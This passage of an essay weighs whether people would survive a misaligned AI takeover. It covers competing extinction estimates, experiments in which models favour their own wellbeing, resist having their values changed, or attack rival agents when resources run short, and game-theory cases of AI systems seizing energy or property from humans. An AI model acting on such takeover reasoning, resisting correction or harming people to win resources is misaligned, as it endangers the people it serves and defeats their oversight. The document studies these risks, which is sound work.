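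A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Christiano points out that humanity would willingly spend more than that on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in official aid in 2024, roughly 0.2% of world output, yet about 670 million people went hungry that year. Greenblatt accepts that people and their organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

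### Indifference and sunlight

Soares's essay is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that if such systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

He gives several reasons an AI might kill people. One is that living things contain energy it could burn. He recalls, though he says he hasn't checked in years, that the living things on a square metre yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land, but all the living matter on Earth holds only about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day or two, so Christiano seems justified in calling it a rounding error. He adds that an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave Earth to freeze, or kill people to stop them building a rival. Another commenter replied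 that an AI could guard people instead, since several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took on the claim that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he works out how much light an AI would give up by leaving a gap in its collectors for Earth:

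(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6,370 km ÷ 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of his fortune would be $77, and he doesn't give strangers $77 just because he can afford to.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Another noted that people would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already had, a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one, but his wealth is little evidence that he wants one. In the same way, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare Earth unless it already cares about something there.

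Christiano could accept all of this, because his argument needs an AI that cares slightly about people, and Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about one that doesn't care at all. Yudkowsky even notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do it with a small fraction of the solar system's resources.

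### Whether slight care would be the right kind

Christiano has a few reasons to expect AI systems to care at least a little about people. People spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, and they evolved to care about them without anyone intending it. AI systems learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind. They will probably also end up with many messy preferences, and only a tiny part of these would have to concern people. He could imagine putting the chance that they care at all as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

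Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a little is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

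An AI with a slight preference for preserving humanity would also have other preferences, and these might lead it to make some changes to humanity first. Similarly, people who love wild nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Soares suspects that people would also try to change a young alien civilisation, for example by teaching it the meaning of friendship even if it hadn't asked.

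Christiano answers that people normally help others by trial and error. If a creature hates the result of someone's help, the helper stops and tries something else. The helper doesn't need a complete theory of what the creature would want if it were wiser, because they can ask it, and people and AI systems can talk to each other. A kind person who couldn't work out how to improve an alien's life could also leave it alone.

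Christiano's argument is stronger on the question of survival alone. Most of the futures that Soares and Yudkowsky list are horrible, but people are still alive in them. During the discussion, Soares himself moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. His objection is still a strong reason not to trust an AI's slight kindness with humanity's future, but it is a weaker reason to expect extinction.

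### Estimates of how many would die

Assuming that misaligned AI systems have already taken over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, on average across the possibilities, and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. By extinction he means that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover.

He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20 per cent likely that a small motive would fall short. This gives

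0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then allows a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. This lowers the 20 per cent to 15 and raises the result to 72 per cent. The AI systems might also not want to expand quickly, which helps people a little more. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

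He adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The struggle to take and keep power, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

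The chances of extinction from the three causes add up to 24 per cent. If humanity had to survive each cause in turn, the total would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22 per cent. Greenblatt rounds to 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points, so the overall expected share of people who die is about half.

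The result depends heavily on the estimated 85 per cent chance that AI systems would care at least slightly about people. One reader accepted Greenblatt's reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it were 12 per cent, the chance that AI systems would care slightly and that this would be enough to spare people would be only about 10 per cent, and industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone.

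Greenblatt's figure also includes motives other than kindness. Aliens might pay an AI to keep humans alive, or the AI might hope that civilisations it can never meet would reward it for doing so. Soares considers some of these arguments confused. Even people who find them plausible would struggle to say how likely they are to be right.

In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together, these estimates imply a one-in-three chance of extinction if an AI took over. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20 per cent, without citing new data.

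Levin, who expects people to fight back and not die passively, gives estimates that are much more divided:

- 29 per cent for extinction, or for a tiny remnant that AI systems keep in zoo-like conditions
- 8 per cent for the death of between 1 and 99 per cent of people
- 63 per cent for the death of fewer than 1 per cent.

These figures seem to include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, Levin expects 89 per cent of people to die. The figures are consistent if takeovers account for the first two groups, 37 per cent in all, and about half of people die in the second group, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

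He compares the outcome to plane crashes. Among airline accidents that kill anyone, he says, roughly half kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the people on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He also doubts that an AI would weigh trade-offs as calmly as Greenblatt imagines, since models that defy people today often seem confused or malicious.

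Levin's comparison to a plane crash fits a sudden attack better than a slow loss of farmland. Everyone on a plane hits the ground at the same moment, but people are spread across every continent and climate. Famines and wars have often killed a third or half of a population without killing the rest.

All these percentages are personal judgements, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. His 15 per cent estimate for extinction through industrial expansion is the most relevant to the danger of an economy that kills people by accident. But it applies only after a takeover, so it does not measure how likely such an economy is to arise.

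### Other reasons to expect protection

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He said a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. A mother will give up far more than a billionth of what she has for her child, so an AI with instincts that strong would easily meet Greenblatt's conditions. But Hinton was describing a research goal, and he said he didn't know how to achieve it technically. Mothers also put their own children first, so an agent that felt this way about its owner's family might bid more aggressively for farmland, at the expense of other families.

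The scientist James Lovelock expected intelligent machines to protect living things out of self-interest. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that they would need a cool planet as much as people do, and would keep plants and other organisms because these help regulate the climate. However, machines tolerate much more heat than people, and they could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even if they did rely on living things, they would need forests and ocean algae rather than people, who are currently making the planet warmer. Lovelock thought the machines might come to see humans much as humans see plants.

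When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting. Others have suggested that AI systems would study humans for clues about any aliens they might meet. But curiosity is a weak protection, since biologists find mice interesting and still kill millions of them. An AI could learn a great deal from a few thousand people, or from computer simulations of them, and it would keep even those few only if it could do nothing more interesting with the same resources. Curiosity might therefore prevent extinction in some cases, but nearly everyone could still die.

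Some people hope instead that AI systems will always need human help, as they do now. But the claim about accidental extinction starts from an economy that can grow without people. Anyone who thinks people will always be necessary should reject that premise, and then does not need an argument about kindness. While the need lasts, it protects the people who do the necessary work and those who feed and train these workers, but it does much less for everyone else.

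### What current models value

Researchers have begun to measure what AI models care about, or at least what they choose when asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

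They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If x's average is higher than y's by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The method works only if the choices are fairly consistent, as they were in larger models. The biggest models' choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time.

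Mazeika and colleagues used these values to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of certain people. If asked directly, the model might deny having these preferences.

These results are disturbing, but they barely weaken the argument that sparing people would take few resources. A model that counts an American life as a tenth of a Japanese one still gives it far more weight than a billionth. An AI that valued its own wellbeing above an American's could keep both itself and the American alive if it had a solar system's worth of energy.

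The exchange rates are also a poor guide to how a model would treat humanity as a whole. They come from a curve on which every doubling of the number of lives adds the same value. If the curve held for very large numbers, saving eight billion people instead of four billion would add only as much value as saving two people instead of one.

Some other findings are more encouraging. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, although a few capable ones were not. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which would help people only if those values were good to begin with. Developers can still change the values of today's systems. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

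Later work casts doubt on how much such choices reveal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently in different deployment contexts, so values measured in one setting may not hold in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences models express and how they behave. An AI that says in a questionnaire that it prefers people to survive might not act on that preference while running a mining company.

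### Care under competition

The argument that AI systems would give up little by sparing people holds only if those that spare people can wait without falling behind rivals. If every AI system slowed down together for a month, they would lose one part in 66 billion of what they could ever reach. If only one of them waited while the economy doubled every year, it would end the month about 6 per cent smaller than its rivals. That loss is proportionally almost four billion times as large, and in a war it could decide who wins. If the economy doubled every month, the one that waited would end up half the size of the others.

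Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days earlier would add almost nothing to the total resources the systems could obtain, but it could greatly increase one system's share. Greenblatt makes an exception to his argument for the same reason. He thinks slight care would not be enough if several AI systems were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate, and any one of them would lose a substantial part of its resources by keeping people alive. He includes this case in the 20 per cent chance he gives to slight care not being enough, so he must think such a race fairly unlikely.

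Soares expects less fighting over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Several AI systems might also reach an agreement, as people in conflict often do. But they could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out, as one commenter on his essay warned.

Competition could also make AI systems stop caring about people. Christiano concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on cases where kindness was a serious handicap. The speed of this change depends heavily on the size of the handicap. If half of all agents cared about people, and each caring agent left a billionth fewer copies than the others in each round of copying, the caring agents' share would take more than four billion rounds to fall to 1 per cent. If they left 6 per cent fewer copies, the fall would take about 74 rounds.

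Experiments give some idea of how AI systems' care for others changes with the sacrifice required, though so far they mostly test how AI systems treat one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five recent models in seven work situations. In one, an agent had just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second agent arrived that could do nothing unless the first gave up some of that time. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern for other agents overall, but it offered comfort more readily than resources, and it showed more concern when helping required less sacrifice.

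The models also showed more concern for some agents than others. Three of them comforted a distressed agent they were managing in 43 per cent of cases, but a struggling equal in only 14 per cent. Claude and Gemini favoured models from their own families. Cassel and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, can't tell whether any of this behaviour reflects real concern. Real concern might help AI systems to cooperate and so avoid the races that Greenblatt worries about, but loyalty to other AI systems could also come at people's expense.

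*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared what it had. The published averages suggest only six trials for each model and set of instructions, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, models trained to be helpful in broadly similar ways behaved very differently when resources ran short.

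In the production web, competition could make AI systems' care for people irrelevant, even without any fighting. If one purchasing agent refused to buy a farmer's field, another firm's agent would buy it the next day. Restraint protects farmland or the climate only if nearly all the large buyers and polluters hold back.

Keeping a few people alive is much easier than protecting everyone. One caring system could feed ten thousand people in a sealed shelter whatever its rivals did to the atmosphere, as long as they left the shelter alone. Suppose there were ten powerful systems and each had an 85 per cent chance of caring, independently of the others. The chance that all ten cared would be only about 20 per cent, but at least one almost certainly would. Systems built on the same model would tend to care or not care together, which makes it more likely than in this example that all of them care,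 and less likely that at least one does. Still, a few caring systems could be enough to prevent human extinction, even if billions of people died.

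## Whether law, property and trade would protect people

A retired couple can live safely in a country where nobody cares about them in particular, as long as others obey the law and the couple can pay the rent. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers hope that people could live among powerful AI systems on similar terms. The systems would need reasons to respect contracts and property, but would not have to be kind.

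### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) compares deciding what robots to build with choosing a country to live in. People forced to move abroad would look for low prices, demand for their skills and safety from theft. They would be unlikely to study a survey of the inhabitants' values. As long as robots are about as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be law-abiding and as productive as possible. Once robots are far more capable, people will have few skills to sell and, like retirees, will mainly need others to respect their property. He expects people to live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world, provided that robots use the same law with people as they use among themselves.

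One reader objected that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that people would gain far more from an economy of AI systems that wanted above all to please them than from trading with systems that wanted something else. Hanson's proposal is therefore more useful as a fallback in case nobody manages to give AI systems the right values, but the systems would then need a selfish reason to obey the law.

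### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives reasons why AI systems might not rob people. If a group of them did, each member would have to wonder whether the others might rob it next. Work and investment would also fall, leaving less for the robbers to buy. Assadi uses Alaska as an example. It has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. On his reasoning, they leave Alaska's wealth alone partly because any of them could be the next victim.

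AI systems would gain less by taking people's property if people owned a smaller share of all wealth. Suppose people own 1 per cent and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems took people's property and shared it out in proportion to what each already had, each would become about 1 per cent richer. A system that thought the robbery would raise its own risk of losing everything by two percentage points should refuse to join in.

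However, robbing people might not make AI systems feel any less safe from one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that humans did not respect the property of dodos, or even of people from other cultures. Settlers who took land from other peoples rarely worried about their own title deeds, because everyone could tell the two groups apart. Humans and machines would be just as easy to distinguish.

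Older AI systems might still side with people, since newer models will eventually make them obsolete too. Similarly, most voters hope to reach 80, which gives them a reason not to seize the property of people over that age. But no AI system expects to become human, so older systems might demand protection only for retired machines.

### Trade as a way out of war

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that trade could give AI systems a stronger reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider systems of roughly human ability whose aims differ from people's. Under present law, a company may delete or retrain an AI system it owns, and the police and courts would help it do so. The system and people therefore each have a reason to disable the other first. In the table, the first number in each cell is what the AI systems get and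 the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI systems leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AI systems gain by attacking whether or not humans attack. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters.

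Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has little to lose. A right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. Suppose the winner of an unopposed attack gets 5,000, and humans use the AI systems for their own ends but leave them 1,500 of that amount. The systems then do better by obeying than by rebelling, which would get them 1,000. Humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. But if the winner of an unopposed attack got only 3,999, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to prevent rebellion and would keep less than 3,000, so no such bargain would suit both sides. AI systems might also expect humans to withdraw the right later.

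Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A court could enforce a small sale, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, but not a peace treaty between humans and AI systems, because the winner of a war could abolish the court. If each side gains 3 units from every sale, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 sales, which is more than it could gain by attacking.

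They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each group still had something to offer the other.

### When peace stops paying

The figure of 1,667 sales assumes that both sides value a future sale as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just mean more sales were needed, but enough impatience would defeat the argument completely. If a player values each sale at a fraction *d* of the one before, all its sales together are worth

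3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one sale a year, an AI system would have to discount the future by less than 0.06 per cent a year. With one sale a day, it could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. Trade therefore has to be large and frequent compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even if an AI system would gain more from trade than from conflict, it will still want to strike first if it expects an attack. If peace is worth 6,000 to it, it should keep trading only while it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights would help here too, as a visible sign that humans intend to trade.

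For trade to protect people, they must also have something worth buying. Because of comparative advantage, AI systems that are short of computer chips might have a reason to pay people to look after their servers. But human workers need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The same reasoning applies to land, so the argument that trade would protect people is weakest in the kind of economy that Critch and Tsimerman describe.

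Peace might also leave people with very little. Suppose a war would destroy 2 per cent of all resources and AI systems would win it 99 times out of 100. On average, AI systems would get 97 per cent of the resources and people about 1 per cent. Both sides would prefer a peaceful division that gave people between 1 and 3 per cent. If people could make a war destroy 20 per cent, they could demand up to 21 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest doing this with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, because losing the chips would hurt AI systems more than people.

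The game treats humanity as a single player. Even a small share could feed everybody if it were divided among them, but the owners of data centres could collect all of humanity's gains from trade while most people had nothing to sell. In the game's terms, the AI systems would still be at peace with humanity while they bought up the fields that fed everyone else, and every contract could be honest.

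### Whose property survived

People who own part of the machine economy could live on the income from it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge disputes that this would keep humanity in charge. He accepts that people could become a class of investors who contribute little or nothing and still collect most of what AI produces, but ownership depends on courts, officials and managers continuing to act for the owners.

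Some owners have kept their wealth for centuries without anyone needing their work. In 1677 the Grosvenor family acquired through marriage the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive districts, and it still owns much of the land.

Poorer people with weaker legal claims have often lost their land. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, covering about a fifth of England. These turned open fields and common land into private plots. Landowners with recognised titles received a share, but many cottagers who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood by custom got little or nothing. The landowners had no reason to fear losing their own land next, since enclosure strengthened their titles.

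The right to own and sell land did not protect Native Americans, who were poor and had little say in the rules. They lost land through both compulsion and ordinary sales. In 1887 their tribes held about 138 million acres. The United States Congress then had reservations divided into individual plots, opened much of the remaining land to settlers, and let many Native American owners sell their plots or lose them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 only about 48 million acres were left.

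In South Africa, the law has both failed to protect the property of people without political control and protected it. A 1913 law limited the Black majority to about 7 per cent of the land, while white people's property remained secure. White South Africans gave up political control in 1994, but only after long negotiations, and the new constitution protected property. A 2017 government audit found that white South Africans still held 72 per cent of the farmland owned by individuals, though they were about 8 per cent of the population.

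The seizure of property can continue even when it does the economic damage Assadi predicts. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Other merchants could not recover the money these victims owed them, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal. But the losses were spread across the whole country, while the Inquisition kept the assets and used them to find more victims, and it lasted until 1821.

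These cases suggest that people without economic or military power keep their property when the same laws protect the property of the powerful. AI systems would find it harder to seize only people's property if both owned shares in the same companies, recorded in the same registers. People would also have to secure these protections before governments stopped needing people, as white South Africans secured theirs before giving up power.

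### Harm that needs no sale

Even perfect respect for property would not keep the air clean or the climate cool. Someone who wants a farm must persuade its owner to sell, but a factory owner can pollute the air without asking anyone, because nobody owns the air.

Victims can sue, but this rarely works when millions of sources contribute to the same harm. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE to make it pay about €17,000 as its share of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake swollen by global warming. Nearly ten years later, in 2025, a German court accepted that a large polluter could be liable in principle, but rejected his claim because the risk to his own house was too small.

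Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a factory earned $1 billion from a process that did $1 of damage to each of 8.2 billion people, the damage would be more than eight times the profit, but no one would go to court over a dollar. Waste heat from machines would also do little harm to each person for a long time before it became deadly. Preventing such harm requires limits on total pollution and heat, which governments would have to enforce on everyone.

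### AI systems as legal persons

AI systems do not own property in their own names under any major legal system. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that rule out legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it said AI systems did not need legal personality.

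These bans may be easy to get around. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a company, put software in control of it and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. An AI system could then buy a farm through the company without being a legal person itself.

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) supports legal rights for AI systems on much the same grounds as Salib and Goldstein. He thinks AI systems with rights would have less reason to rebel or steal, though he expects the public to dislike the idea at first. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, by contrast, robots outvote and outspend humans partly because they have comparable rights.

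Salib and Goldstein would grant far fewer rights than this. They would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves without human oversight or keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They also suggest banning AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, and requiring them to report how they use their computing power. A system that broke these rules would face a penalty based on how much power it stood to gain, because the violation might cause no immediate harm.

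These limits would prevent much of the political harm in the scenario. But an AI system with the right to own property could still buy a field and cover it with solar panels, and none of the proposed duties would stop it. Denying AI systems rights would not solve this either, because the company that owned an agent could buy the field instead. Only a rule about how the land is used would keep it producing food, whoever bought it.

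### What states would have to enforce

Governments already use versions of most of the measures that could protect people from a machine economy.

| Measure | What it would protect | What states would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on machine output | People's income | Measure the output and stop firms moving it to untaxed countries |
| Public ownership of machines or shares | People's income | Keep control of the assets and stop later governments diverting the money |
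| Protected farmland and habitat | Food, water and wild species | Refuse higher bids for the land and remove illegal buildings |
| Limits on emissions and heat | Air and climate | Monitor large sources worldwide and shut down offenders |
| Limits on what agents may own | Land and political control | Find out who controls each company |

Alaska's oil fund shows the promise and the weakness of public ownership. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. But in 2016 the governor cut the planned dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Other states have never seized Alaska's wealth, but its own government could still reduce what each resident received. People who depended on a similar payment for food would need a much stronger legal claim.

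Farmland is easier to protect because inspectors can see what is on it. China aims to keep at least 120 million hectares under cultivation, and in 2024 Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on farmland. Such rules hold even when panels would earn many times more than wheat, as long as the government resists pressure to grant exceptions. Countries that import much of their food would also depend on other governments' rules. Japan, for example, grows less than 40 per cent of the calories its people eat.

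Limits on emissions must cover almost every country, or factories will move to the places without them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that someone was still making one of the banned gases. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Companies had affordable substitutes for most of these chemicals, but a growing economy has no substitute for energy. Nearly all the energy it uses ends up as waste heat, which no treaty limits today.

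Limits on what agents may own also have a precedent. In 1932 North Dakota voters barred companies from owning farmland so that families would keep it, though the state has since added some exceptions. A similar law for AI systems would fail if officials couldn't tell who controlled a buyer. In 2025 the US government stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, which would make such a law harder to enforce.

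A single country could help its people by protecting farmland, even if other countries did nothing. Taxes on machines would need more cooperation because computing can move abroad more easily than a farm, and a limit on the planet's heat would need nearly all the major economies to take part. All three measures require a state that can overrule its richest companies, and a state might lose that ability once those companies run its police, tax offices and power stations.
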